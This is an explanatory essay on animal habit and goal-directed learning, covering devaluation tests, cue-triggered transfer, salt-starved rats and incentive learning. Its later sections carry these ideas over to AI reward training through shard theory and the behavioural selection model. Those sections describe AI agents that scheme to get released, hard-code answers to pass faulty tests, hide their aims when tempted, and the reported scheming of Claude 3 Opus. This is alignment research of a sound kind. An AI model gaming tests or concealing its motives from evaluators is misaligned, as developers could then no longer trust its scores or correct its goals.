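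Bouton sees a parallel with extinction, in which an animal stops responding because the response no longer earns a reward. An extinguished response often comes back when the animal moves to a different box, so extinction must have suppressed the original learning in one place without erasing it. On this view, habit learning likewise follows goal-directed learning and suppresses it only in the place where the habit formed. This conflicts with the theory of Perez and Dickinson, who assume that forming a habit erases the knowledge behind the goal-directed action. When Manusky and colleagues silenced part of the striatum, their mice adjusted to devaluation again, which is also evidence against erasure.

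Surprise can have the same effect as a move. In one of the Vermont experiments, rats with a well-practised habit kept pressing for pellets that they had learned to avoid. Rats with the same history pressed less if they had just had 30 minutes of free access to an unrelated kind of pellet in their home cages. Bouton suggests that the human experiments of de Wit and colleagues may have created habits that some unnoticed feature of the procedure then switched off. This is possible, but it is hard to test without knowing which feature was responsible.

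Everyday triggers are often more specific than a whole room, so Thrailkill, Bouton and their colleagues also trained rats to press a lever for pellets that were available only during a 30-second tone. The rats learned to press 30 to 40 times a minute during the tone and fewer than ten times a minute otherwise. Even after 66 sessions and more than 1,000 rewarded presses, they pressed less once the pellets had become associated with illness, which suggests that the pressing had not become a habit. When a lever works all the time, about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to form a habit.

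The reason was that only half of the tones had led to a pellet. When every tone led to at least one, and the total number of rewarded presses stayed the same, the pressing did become a habit. Bouton's explanation is that animals stop paying attention to an action once its result is predictable, and that an action performed without attention is a habit. Rats that started pressing when a lever slid into the box were an exception, because they formed a habit whether or not every appearance of the lever led to food.

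The rats whose tone brought a pellet only half the time may have had a cue-triggered goal, or they may have wanted pellets all along and used the tone to tell when pressing would work. Rats may also use places this way. Trask and Bouton (2014), in *Contextual control of operant behavior*, trained rats in one box where a lever brought one food and a chain brought another. In a second box, the foods were swapped. They report evidence that rats learn which action brings which food in which place. So a rat that prefers the lever in one box and the chain in the other may want the same food in both.

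### Cues that never accompanied the action

Experiments on Pavlovian-instrumental transfer keep the cue and the action apart until the test, so practice can't have made the cue a trigger for the action. In the first stage, the animal learns that a cue, such as a tone, comes with food, with no lever to press. In the second, it learns to press a lever for food, without the tone. In the third, which is the test, it has the lever and hears the tone from time to time, but pressing earns nothing. Any extra pressing during the tone is the transfer.

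A test of specific transfer needs two cues, two foods and two actions. If a tone has signalled pellets and a clicker has signalled sugar, the tone makes a rat favour the lever that used to produce pellets, and the clicker makes it favour the lever that used to produce sugar. A test of general transfer uses a cue for one food and a lever that earned a different food. If the cue still raises pressing, it must do more than remind the animal of what the lever produced.

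The main question in this research has been whether the cue's effect depends on the current value of the food. *Sensory-Specific Satiety Dissociates General and Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer* (2022) reports separate tests of general and specific transfer in rats. The test of general transfer compared three groups of eight rats: one was hungry, one had filled up on the food that the cue signalled, and one had filled up on a food that was not used in training. The cue increased pressing only in the hungry rats. Filling up on the unrelated food removed the effect just as well, so the effect apparently depended on hunger rather than on the value of the particular food that the cue signalled. The full rats still went to the food tray in response to the cue, so they had not forgotten what it meant.

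Specific transfer persisted after the same treatment. When rats had filled up on one or both foods, each cue still made them favour the lever that had earned the matching food. In an earlier experiment described there, specific transfer also persisted in rats that were no longer hungry, though it was much smaller. Brain studies in rats and people also suggest that the two forms of transfer are separate, because they link them to different regions.

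Peter Holland reported in 2004 that specific transfer survives devaluation by illness. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* describes an experiment of this kind in which rats pulled a chain for one food and pressed a lever for another. After the experimenters paired one food with a toxin, the rats worked less for it overall, but the cue for that food still increased their work for it by as much as before. Holland also found that general transfer survived devaluation, which contradicts the 2022 result. The evidence that general transfer depends on the food's value is therefore less settled than the evidence that specific transfer can occur without it.

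Smokers behave like the rats in specific transfer. Hogarth and Chase reported in 2011 that smoking a cigarette before the test reduced people's craving and made them work less for tobacco, but a tobacco cue increased their work for it as much as ever. Health warnings had a similar result, as did nicotine replacement therapy in a later study by Hogarth. In all three cases, people worked less for cigarettes when no cue was present, so the devaluation had some effect, but the cue's effect was added to that lower baseline.

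### When the outcome is disgusting

In *Cue-elicited food seeking is eliminated with aversive outcomes following outcome devaluation*, Eder and Dignath (2015) suspected that these devaluations had been too mild. After smoking, the smokers in Hogarth and Chase's study still made more than 40 per cent of their responses for tobacco, and smokers know they will soon want another cigarette. So Eder and Dignath made a drink taste very bad.

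Their volunteers learned that some pictures of spices went with red lemonade, some with yellow lemonade, and some with a storage can, a neutral outcome. They then learned that one key poured the red lemonade and another the yellow. In the transfer test, they saw the spice pictures one at a time and could press either key. Every nine presses earned 2.5 millilitres of real lemonade, which they had to drink after each half of the test. The experimenters then mixed a foul-tasting additive into one lemonade, let the volunteers taste it, and ran the test again.

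A second experiment with new volunteers followed the same steps, except that nobody had to drink anything after the tests. The experimenters said they would bottle the lemonade for people to take home.

| Average presses per picture | Picture for the same lemonade | Neutral picture |
|---|---|---|
| Drunk straight away: before the bad taste | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| Drunk straight away: spoiled lemonade | 3.5 | 3.2 |
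| Drunk straight away: good lemonade | 19.9 | 16.2 |
| Bottled to take home: before the bad taste | 21.3 | 14.5 |
| Bottled to take home: spoiled lemonade | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Bottled to take home: good lemonade | 33.4 | 29.5 |

When people had to drink what they earned, the matching picture no longer made them work harder for the spoiled lemonade, though it still did for the good one. In a second experiment, where they could take the lemonade home, the picture more than doubled their work for the spoiled drink. With a neutral picture, people in the second experiment pressed just as little as in the first, yet the matching picture still increased their pressing. Low pressing therefore probably doesn't explain why the effect disappeared in the first experiment.

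The second result is less certain because it reached significance only in a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. It also leaves open why delay mattered, since the volunteers could pour bad lemonade down the sink and so had little to lose by going along with the picture. Even so, the pattern agrees with a study of rats by Colwill and Rescorla. Pairing sugar solution with illness in the standard way left transfer intact, but when the experimenters put the solution directly into the rats' mouths during the pairings, so that the rats could not avoid it, the cue no longer made them work harder for it.

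There are two explanations of specific transfer. The first is that the cue brings to mind features of the food, such as its taste or texture, and this triggers the action that used to produce it, without any check on whether the food is still worth having. The second is that people treat the cue as a hint about which action will be rewarded. The second is almost certainly at least partly right, because people's choices reversed when experimenters told them that the cues showed which action would *not* be rewarded. Adding a demanding second task removed this reversed effect but did not affect ordinary transfer. This suggests that reasoning about the cue takes effort and that a simpler process works alongside it.

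In their later review of this research, Eder and Dignath explain the effect of a strong devaluation in terms of control. They argue that the cue always creates a tendency to act, which people resist only when doing so is worth the effort. Suppose the effort of resisting is as bad for a person as losing two units of value. A satisfied smoker who would be only one unit worse off by giving in to a tobacco cue won't resist it, but someone who would be six units worse off by drinking something disgusting will. The account also fits an experiment with invented currencies, in which making a currency worthless reduced transfer but doubling its value didn't increase it. If the cue acted through the outcome's value, doubling that value should have increased transfer too. Eder and Dignath fitted the theory to these results after the fact, but it also predicts that in a difficult task, where resisting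 takes more effort, people should follow the cue even towards a disgusting outcome.

### Craving, and wanting without liking

Drug users often react strongly to the sight of a syringe or a familiar bar. Researchers call this cue reactivity and measure it by asking people how much they crave the drug and recording bodily changes such as heart rate or sweating. According to *Cue-Elicited Brain Activity and Treatment Outcomes in Substance Use Disorders*, a meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies, 40 to 60 per cent of people treated for addiction relapse, and an earlier meta-analysis found that cue-triggered craving plays a significant part in drug use and relapse. *Genes, Cognition, and Their Interplay in Methamphetamine Use Disorder*, a review, also links stronger reactions to a higher risk of relapse and reports that poor inhibitory control makes the reactions worse.

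A link between craving and relapse doesn't show whether a cue leads to drug use through a goal or a habit. *Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances* (Watson, de Wit and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of teenagers who at first go to the bar at a party to feel sociable and may later go there out of habit, with the party prompting the drinking in both cases.

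Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge have proposed that addiction separates wanting a drug from liking it. In their theory, repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine system overreact to drug cues, which become attractive and trigger craving. Psychologists call this pull incentive salience. It can grow while the pleasure of the drug declines, so someone may feel driven towards a drug they no longer enjoy and have firmly decided to avoid. The theory therefore predicts that behaviour can be insensitive to devaluation without being a habit, because a cue can create wanting even when the person expects little pleasure. Experiments on salt-deprived rats have since directly tested the link between cues and wanting.

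A cue can also produce movement towards food without any learned action. Hershberger built what Watson and colleagues call a "looking glass world" for hungry chicks, in which a food bowl moved away twice as fast as a chick ran towards it and came closer twice as fast as the chick ran away. The chicks could eat only by running away from the bowl, but most of them kept running towards it. They were plainly motivated to get the food, but the sight of the bowl drew them towards it, and this outweighed anything they learned about the result of running. Their approach was not a habit formed through being rewarded for it in this set-up.

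### Habits and cue-triggered motivation

Sorting these findings by the four possibilities set out earlier shows that animals can depend on a cue in quite different ways.

| Finding | Cue absent, or a different place | Cue present, outcome devalued | Closest possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing during a tone that always brought food | Very little pressing | Continues | Habit |
| Pressing during a tone that brought food half the time | Very little pressing | Falls | Standing goal, with the tone showing when pressing works, or a cue-triggered goal |
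| Long-practised pressing in its training box | Less pressing, which devaluation reduces | Falls little, if at all | Habit in that box, standing goal elsewhere |
| Pressing in the junk-food place | The same amount, but guided by value | Continues, or falls only briefly | A standing goal that the place keeps from guiding the choice |
| Specific transfer | Presses, but less | The cue's effect survives unless the outcome is bad enough | Cue-strengthened action |
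| General transfer | Presses, but less | The cue's effect disappeared in full rats, but survived in Holland's study | Between a cue-strengthened action and a cue-triggered goal |

The clearest habit in the table is pressing by the rats whose tone always brought a pellet. These rats had earned a great many pellets by pressing during that tone.

General transfer can't arise this way. The cue was never present when pressing earned food, and it signalled a different food from the one the lever produced, so the rat had no chance to form a bond between the cue and pressing. The cue seems to have raised the rat's motivation for food, so the rat worked harder at the only action available. In the 2022 experiments this extra work disappeared once the rats were full, whereas the full mice in Manusky and colleagues' experiment kept pressing out of habit. Unlike a habit, which is tied to one action, motivation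 raised by a cue can drive any action that might satisfy it, including one the animal has never performed with the cue present.

That is still not a cue-triggered goal in the full sense, because the rats in transfer experiments also pressed when there was no cue. They already wanted food, and the cue added to that desire. Feeding experiments come closer to showing a cue switching on a motivation. Kendig and colleagues cite studies in which rats learned to associate a cue with food while hungry, and the cue later made them eat when they were no longer hungry. They also cite similar studies in people. But the food was already in front of the animals, so these studies don't show whether the cue would have led them to plan and carry out an action to get it.

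## Salt-starved and thirsty rats: when a change of need changes behaviour

Experimenters can change what an outcome is worth to an animal by changing the animal's needs instead of spoiling the food. Two lines of research using this method on rats have produced results that seem to conflict. Rats that suddenly needed salt went straight to a signal for very salty water, although they had always avoided that signal. Hungry rats that became thirsty did not favour the action that earned a drink unless they had already had that drink while thirsty.

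### The salt experiment

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge fitted 12 rats with tubes that squirted liquid into their mouths. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a distinctive sound, followed by a squirt of water about three times saltier than seawater. A second lever, with a different sound, was followed by a squirt of sugar solution, and a third was followed by nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away whenever the salt lever appeared, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

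One night the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of salt deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day the salt lever appeared again, but no salt water followed. The rats approached, sniffed and nibbled the lever the first time it appeared, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more active. Several days later, when their salt levels had recovered, the salt lever partly repelled them again.

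A stored value can't explain this. Suppose each salty squirt gives a reward of −1 to a model-free learner with a learning rate of 0.2. After 50 pairings the lever's stored value is almost exactly −1, and it is still −1 when the lever first appears after the injection. Each appearance without salt water then moves the value a fifth of the way to zero, to −0.8, −0.64 and so on. It never becomes positive, so the learner might stop avoiding the lever, but the stored value wouldn't make it gnaw the lever.

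The gnawing wasn't an old habit either, because the rats had never gnawed the salt lever before. They had nibbled the sugar lever, and Robinson and Berridge accept that this may have made it easier for another lever to become attractive. But that doesn't explain why the salt lever became attractive and the third lever did not.

The attraction depended on the cue and the need together. In 21 other rats, the experimenters measured a protein that marks recently active neurons. Activity in the brain's reward circuits rose most in rats that needed salt and also saw the salt lever, while the need alone produced smaller increases in fewer places. The rats' motivation followed the current value of salt, but gnawing the lever was not a goal-directed action in Dolan and Dayan's sense, since it brought them nothing. It was more like the behaviour of Hershberger's chicks, which ran towards a food bowl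 that retreated from them.

### Learning what a drink is worth

Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, describe experiments that seem to contradict this. Anthony Dickinson and G. R. Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar solution and the other for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty and ran an extinction test. Sugar solution relieves thirst and dry pellets don't, yet the rats worked more for the solution only if they had earlier consumed both while thirsty. Psychologists call this incentive learning, meaning that an animal learns what an outcome is worth in a particular state of need by consuming it in that state.

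Lopez and colleagues tested the idea with rats that went from thirsty to not thirsty. For six days, 32 rats alternated between 22.5 hours without water and free access to it. Half of them drank a flavoured solution on their thirsty days, and half drank it on the other days. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the solution. Before the extinction test, half of each group had unlimited water. The table shows how much the rats pressed in the test, as a percentage of their pressing in the last training session.

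| Had first drunk the solution when | Tested when | Lever earns nothing | Lever earns the solution again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% | 71% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% | 77% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% | 96% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% | 85% |

In the extinction test, the rats in the first row pressed significantly less than the rest. The rats in the second row had also drunk their fill of water but pressed as much as in training. Once the lever delivered the solution again, both of these groups pressed less than the thirsty ones, relative to training, so the solution was worth less to rats that weren't thirsty. Each group had only eight rats, so the exact percentages are not reliable.

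A second experiment ruled out the possibility that the box had affected the rats' pressing by reminding them of the solution, regardless of what they knew about the lever. Each of 24 rats drank one solution while thirsty and another while not thirsty, then learned to earn one with the lever and the other with the chain. After unlimited water, the rats did less of the action that had earned the solution they had drunk while not thirsty. Both solutions were equally linked to the box, so the rats must have used what they knew about which action earned which solution.

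Rats can also get this experience after training. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995) that rats that were no longer hungry pressed less for pellets only if they had eaten some while not hungry between training and test. Balleine and Dickinson had reported in 1991 that even after food was paired with illness, rats pressed less only if they tasted the food again before the test. Adams and Dickinson's rats would have had that chance during their repeated pairings of food and illness.

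Incentive learning does not seem to be necessary in every case. Robert Rescorla published evidence in 1992 and 1994 that it may not be needed after illness. Rats that changed from thirst to hunger, rather than from hunger to thirst, favoured the action for sugar solution without incentive learning. Shipley and Colwill found in 1996 that newly thirsty rats worked more for a weak sugar solution straight away. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result and suggested that weak sugar solution tastes much like water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty. If so, what an animal learns about one outcome can carry over to a similar one.

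### The lever and the flap

To get food in many of these boxes, a rat has to press a lever and then push open a flap in front of the food tray. In 1992 Balleine found that hunger affected these two actions differently. Some rats had trained while hungry and had never eaten the pellets while full. When he tested them full, they kept pressing the lever but rarely opened the flap. Rats that had trained while full and then became hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. Unlike lever pressing, flap opening changed with the rat's need without incentive learning.

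The flap may have smelled of food, so experimenters also trained rats to perform two actions in a fixed order. In one experiment, sugar solution followed the second action, and the rats became ill after training. Tasting the solution again before the test reduced the first action but not the second. The need for incentive learning therefore seems to depend on how close an action is to the outcome, not just on the smell of the tray.

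Dickinson noticed something similar in himself on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he set out to buy more watermelon, and felt nauseous only when he got near the stalls.

A devaluation test can therefore give opposite results for the same animal in the same session. An experimenter who recorded only the lever would conclude that these rats were insensitive to the value of food, while one who recorded only the flap would conclude that they were sensitive to it.

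### Why the results differ

Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational control of goal directed action*, proposed that needs affect behaviour by two routes. A cue for an outcome can motivate an animal according to its present need, even if the animal has never had that outcome in that state. But the value that guides a choice of action has to be learned from experience. The salt lever was a cue, so the rats' response to it could change at once, whereas pressing for a drink depended on what the rat had learned the drink was worth.

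To explain how a cue can take on a value it never had, Dayan and Berridge (2014) argue in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that the salt lever made the rats expect a particular taste, separately from how unpleasant that taste had been. The brain could then value saltiness according to the body's current state. This may not require elaborate planning, because rats can make a similar adjustment even after removal of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain.

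An earlier model by Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, puts the change into a formula. For a cue that comes just before its outcome, a simplified version is:

present value of the cue = learned value + log κ

κ (kappa) stands for the state of the body and brain. It equals 1 in the state in which the animal learned about the cue, and since log 1 is 0, a learned value of −1 stays at −1. If salt need raises κ to 7.4, adding its natural logarithm, about 2, raises the value to +1. But if κ rose by the same amount for every cue, the sugar lever would have become more attractive too. The brain has to apply the change to salt alone, which requires knowing which lever signals salt. Dayan and Berridge acknowledge that the model describes the change but not how the brain calculates it, and that nobody has yet proposed a full algorithm.

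Daw, Niv and Dayan explain the thirsty rats' behaviour with their theory that the more certain estimate controls an action. An unfamiliar need makes planning less certain. Suppose the uncertainty is 0.04 for the plan and 0.10 for the stored value. If being thirsty for the first time in the box adds 0.10 to the plan's uncertainty, that uncertainty rises to 0.14 and the stored value controls the action instead. Drinking while thirsty removes the extra uncertainty, so the plan regains control. On this view, the rat can already work out that the drink is worth more, but an old habit overrides the calculation. Expectations based on a cue may be more certain, because they don't depend on whether an action will work.

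Drugs that block dopamine receptors weaken the pull of reward cues but leave incentive learning intact, which is some evidence that the two rely on separate mechanisms. Dayan and Berridge still regard the question as open.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to inform AI safety, has tried to explain both sets of results together. In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), he argued that a system that learns about reward only from past rewards could not do what the salt-deprived rats did. That rules out all model-free learning and some planning systems, but not a planner that can use its true reward function to evaluate imagined outcomes. Byrnes has since withdrawn the essay, which he says contains many mistakes, in favour of a revised account from 2024.

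In the revised account, the brain learns both a general estimate of how well things are going and narrow forecasts of bodily events, such as a salty taste. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem combine the narrow forecasts with information about the body's current state. The salt lever produces the same forecast before and after the injection, but the circuits treat that forecast as bad when the body has enough salt and as good when it doesn't.

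Byrnes suggests that the narrow forecasts weaken quickly as more time and more steps separate the rat from the outcome, while the general estimate still applies at earlier steps. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt water arrived as it withdrew. A rat that presses a lever for a drink, by contrast, still has to walk to the tray and open the flap. On this account, the rat at the lever has only the general estimate it learned in its old state of need, and the narrow forecast doesn't matter until the rat reaches the flap, where the drink is close.

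Robinson and Berridge cite studies in which rats with a new salt need did not favour actions that would produce salt until they had tasted it in that state. This is evidence against treating salt as a special case, even though a shortage can kill and evolution may have prepared rats for it. In one experiment from 1983, some rats earned salt water with a lever and received plain water free, while others earned plain water and received salt water free. When both groups needed salt, they pressed equally often, and they pressed more if they had tasted more salt water in the box. The box had apparently become a cue that made the rats more active in general without directing them to the right action, which makes their pressing a cue-strengthened action.

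Byrnes's account fits these results and the difference between lever and flap, but it is still a hypothesis. Byrnes points out that the rats in the salt experiment may at some point have been slightly short of salt and enjoyed something mildly salty. If so, they had a little of the experience that the experimenters meant to rule out.

### What a trained system would need

Behaviour can follow a change in an outcome's value only if something connects the animal's present state, the outcome it predicts and the action. Dickinson and Dawson's rats were thirsty and had learned what each action produced, but without incentive learning their thirst and this knowledge did not affect which action they chose.

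Engineers can build part of this connection into an artificial agent. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) reports that a reinforcement-learning agent could reproduce the interaction between salt need and salt taste once it had a drive function, which measures how far the body is from its ideal state. In an invented example, the ideal salt level is 10 and a drink adds 3. An agent at 10 that drinks moves from 0 to 3 units away from the ideal, for a reward of −3. An agent at 6 moves from 4 units away to 1, for a reward of +3. To choose correctly before its first drink in a new state, the agent must also predict that an action will bring salt and work out the reward in advance.

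None of these researchers tested a language model, so any comparison is an inference. A language model has no hunger or thirst, and no innate circuit that turns a need into a value. It can get information about its present situation from text, such as a message that nobody will run the code it is writing. Its training on text also gives it a lot to draw on when predicting what actions lead to. It is uncertain whether these predictions would change an action that reward training has strengthened. For example, a model might correctly explain that running the tests is now pointless and still run them.

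A coding agent that keeps trying to produce working code when such code has become worthless is not necessarily acting out of habit. Its training may never have included a case in which working code was worthless, so it may be like a rat that has not had the drink since its needs changed. The agent might also behave differently at different steps, for example by still running the tests out of routine but no longer fixing the errors they reveal.

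## How reward training could tie motivations to situations

In 2022, AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, the idea that learning from reward gives a brain or a trained network many separate motivations, each active in situations like those that formed it. A shard is a computation that exists because past reward strengthened it, and it influences decisions when the situation activates it. Pope and Turner developed the theory for people, but they also expect it to apply to AI systems trained by reward.

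Their main example is a baby drinking juice. Inborn circuits detect the sugar and produce a reward, which strengthens whatever computations were active just before, such as reaching towards a pouch in front of the baby. The baby becomes more likely to reach when it next sees a pouch. Another time, the pouch is behind the baby. The baby happens to turn round, reach and drink, and the reward strengthens the turning too. The baby is also learning to predict what it will see and hear, which doesn't require reward, and it learns that juice can be in another room. Reward can then strengthen thinking about where the juice might be.

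By this point a habit has become something close to a cue-triggered goal. Pope and Turner use the word "shard" for both habits and cue-triggered goals. Finding a shard in a trained system would therefore show that its behaviour depends on the situation, but researchers would need a devaluation test to find out whether a goal was involved.

David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), says the inborn circuits might crudely strengthen every computation that started in the last 30 seconds. When a baby gets hold of a lollipop, that would include moving towards a bright red disc, but also any twitches on the way. Over many rewards, the twitches gain little because they don't reliably lead to sugar, while anything that regularly comes before sugar keeps gaining. The learner ends up with many partial stand-ins for the reward, which can also link up. For example, if crying brings a lollipop into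 view, the reward strengthens both the crying and the reaching.

Several shards may be active at once. Pope and Turner compare this to bidding, in which each shard makes plans that lead to its goal more likely. A baby, for example, may go back and forth between a bottle and an interesting adult. Udell applies the idea to a drinker who carefully avoids bars but drinks heavily once something brings alcohol to mind. Most of this person's motivations favour staying away, and they guide behaviour as long as no cue activates the one that favours drinking.

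### Why reward need not become the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues against assuming that a system trained by reward will want reward. By his strict test, a person who wanted reward itself would reliably choose the brain's reward signal without pizza over pizza without the signal.

Turner's example for machines is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations active at the time, which concern the rubbish and the bin. Later the robot learns that the button causes the reward. It could now press the button itself, but this knowledge alone gives it no motive to do so, because training has never strengthened any computation aimed at the button. Turner compares reward to a chisel because it shapes the system but is not the system's purpose.

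Turner argues that training selects as strongly for wanting anything that always goes along with reward as for wanting reward itself. This is an answer to the objection that training should favor a system that wants reward because it would get the most. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red one, then wanting reward, wanting the object and wanting red things all earn the same score. Experiments on networks trained to reach objects in mazes have since provided evidence on what happens when such features no longer occur together. Evolution is also a counterexample to the objection, since it selected people for leaving descendants without making that their overriding aim.

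The argument has limits, some of which Turner has pointed out. It concerns model-free methods that adjust a policy directly from reward, and the 2022 essay did not analyse systems that start as language models. That omission now matters a great deal because a language model has read about rewards and graders before its reward training begins. It may therefore think about what the grader rewards from the first episode, and reward can strengthen that thought like any other. Partly for this reason, Turner now thinks training is more likely to produce a system that aims at reward than he once did, though he still doesn't expect this to be the usual result. Researchers have begun to test this by changing what models believe about their graders.

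### One rewarded action, in numbers

A very small policy shows how reward can tie an action to a cue. Let the chance of pressing a lever be:

chance of pressing = σ(θ·x)

Here x has a 1 for each cue that is present and a 0 for each that is absent, and θ holds one weight per cue. The product θ·x adds up the weights of the cues that are present, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns that sum into a probability. If all the weights are zero, the probability is 0.5.

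After each press, a simple policy-gradient rule changes the weights:

change in a cue's weight = step size × reward × (1 − chance of pressing) × x

Suppose the only cue is a red light, and the agent presses while it is on and gets a reward of 1. With a step size of 1, the light's weight rises by 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.5. The chance of pressing rises to σ(0.5), or 0.62, when the light is on, but stays at 0.5 when it is off, because the light's weight then has no effect. After ten rewarded presses under the light, the chance is 0.91 with the light on and still 0.5 with it off.

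Now the developer stops training, which freezes the weights, and makes the reward worthless. The chance of pressing under the light is still 0.91, because the formula has no term for the reward or its value. The reward affected pressing only by changing the weight during training. This matches the habit in the four possibilities, except that this agent also presses half the time without the light.

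In this simplest version, continuing the training would not help either, because a reward of 0 leaves the weight unchanged. Engineers usually subtract the expected reward from the actual one, so that an action that earns less than expected becomes less likely. If the agent had made one rewarded press under the light, then pressed again with an expected reward of 1 and got 0, the light's weight would fall from 0.5 to 0.12.

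The agent usually sees more than the light. If the lever is always visible and has its own weight, the first rewarded press under the red light adds 0.5 to both the lever's weight and the light's. The chance of pressing is then 0.73 with the light on and 0.62 with it off, so the light strengthens an action that the agent would often perform anyway. If the agent then makes one rewarded press under a blue light and one under a green light, the lever's weight will have increased three times and each colour's weight only once.

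| Rewarded press | Weight gained by that colour | Weight of the lever afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First, under red | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second, under blue | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Third, under green | 0.29 | 1.17 |

Under a yellow light, which the agent has never seen, the chance of pressing is now 0.76. Varied training has made pressing depend on what the situations have in common rather than on the particular cues. But the agent would press just as often if the pellets were worthless, so an action that carries over to new settings is not necessarily goal-directed.

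### When training would favour a goal

Unlike this small policy, a large network can form internal features for almost anything in its input, including whether an outcome is currently worth having. Suppose "pellets are worth having" is one of the cues in x. If the pellets are always worth having during training, this cue is always present, and its weight changes with the lever's. Training then doesn't push the agent to rely on one cue more than the other.

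That changes if the pellets are sometimes worthless and pressing for them then earns a reward of −1. In a simple example that ignores the lever's own weight, the weights of the red light and the pellets' worth start at zero. The agent presses four times under the light, with the pellets alternately worth having and worthless. The light's weight rises and falls, ending at 0.09, while the weight of the pellets' worth climbs to 0.85. The agent now presses more when the pellets are worth having than when they aren't. Rats trained with two levers for two foods also tend to stay sensitive to devaluation, though their training varied the link between actions and outcomes instead.

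Even this agent may not have a goal, because the sign it has learned to respond to, which shows that pellets are worthless, could be just another cue. A goal-directed agent would also adjust to bad news of a kind it never met in training.

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025) give a reason to expect broader motivations from more varied training. They consider an agent that has no ready-made motivation for a new training task but knows what would earn a high score. If it acts on that knowledge, reward strengthens the general motivation behind the action but not a narrow habit from an earlier task. They compare this to a language model learning from text. Each passage strengthens both the memory of that passage and general patterns that help with many others, and the general patterns gain more overall because they apply more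 often.

Long tasks should also favor prediction over stored responses. An agent whose tasks run to hundreds of steps will keep meeting situations in which it has never earned a reward. Stored responses to particular situations are no use there, but predicting what the next command will do may help.

Narrow motivations may also survive training, for several reasons. Mallen and Shlegeris note that developers may use only a few kinds of reward, such as test results and ratings from another model, and one motivation for each could be enough for a perfect score. Narrow responses are also quicker than reasoning about outcomes, and developers don't train systems until their behaviour is perfect. Many current models probably finish reward training without trying some of the tricks that would have earned more reward, so training never strengthens them.

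### Different motivations behind the same score

The behavioural selection model generalises this reasoning. In this model, an AI's decisions result from many computations that gain or lose influence during training. To predict which ones last, a researcher draws a causal diagram from the agent's actions, through its reward, to its influence after release. A motivation should last if it leads to actions that cause training to keep it.

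A coding agent might be rewarded for the number of tests it passes plus a rating from another model. Mallen and Shlegeris find three kinds of motivation that could earn it the highest possible reward. The agent might pursue the reward itself, or something close to it, such as being the version that the developer releases. It might scheme, earning high scores so that it is released and can later pursue some long-term aim, even one as odd as making paperclips. Or it might have a mix of motivations, such as passing every test, including faulty ones, and pleasing the rating model, in proportions that happen to produce the highest reward.

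An intention to do what the developer wants can score lower than all of these. For example, if a test is wrong, an agent that writes correct code fails it, while one that writes whatever the test accepts passes.

The three kinds behave differently when the situation changes. Developers can run an "honest test", in which they credibly offer the agent a high reward for doing something harmful. An agent that wants reward accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train this tendency out. An agent that wants to be released refuses to avoid giving itself away, and a schemer may do the same. A patchwork's response depends on which of its motivations the offer activates. Mallen later clarified that the model's main point is that motivations that produce identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results after release. Mallen also thinks that a patchwork fitted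 to the training tasks is less likely to cheat skilfully in unfamiliar ways than an agent that wants high scores.

In the model, context-dependent goals belong to the patchwork. Mallen and Shlegeris distinguish a goal that is present only in some contexts from one that is always present but that the agent can act on only in some. An agent may always want to pass faulty tests, but the desire has no effect when there are none. The same problem arises with the person who walks past a closed kiosk and still wants coffee. They add that scheming can also depend on context. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus has schemed to protect animal welfare in some situations and to avoid causing long-term harm in others, although it may have cared about both throughout.

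A change in beliefs can look like a change in goals. Suppose an agent that wants to please its developers gets a low score for refusing to hard-code the answer a faulty test expects. Training might make it want to hard-code such answers, or might convince it that the developers wanted this all along. Mallen and Shlegeris note that the agent would behave differently in these two cases if the developers later persuaded it that they don't want hard-coded answers. The agent with the false belief should stop. A devaluation test on an AI could use the same kind of message.

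The model doesn't predict which of the equally successful motivations an agent will have. Other considerations bear on that question, but they favour different motivations. A single broad goal may take fewer weights to store than many narrow ones. Scheming is favoured because there are many more possible long-term aims than ways of wanting reward. But a schemer has to work out each time why a high score serves its aim, which takes longer than just wanting the score. Nobody knows how to weigh these considerations, so the model is more useful for identifying which motivations evaluators need to tell apart than for predicting which ones they will find.

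The order of training may also matter more than it does in the model. If a developer penalises an agent early on for a trick, the agent may never try a subtler version that would have earned more reward. Its final motivations then depend on the path training took, as one would expect from shard theory. Mallen and Shlegeris consider this plausible and accept that their model would be of little help in that case.

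### Characters as another source of context dependence

A language model can behave differently in different situations even if reward has not built a separate motivation for each. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) starts with the training that comes before any reward. To predict the next word of a novel, a speech or a forum argument, a model has to represent what the people in the text believe and want, and it learns to imitate a huge range of characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly deal with.

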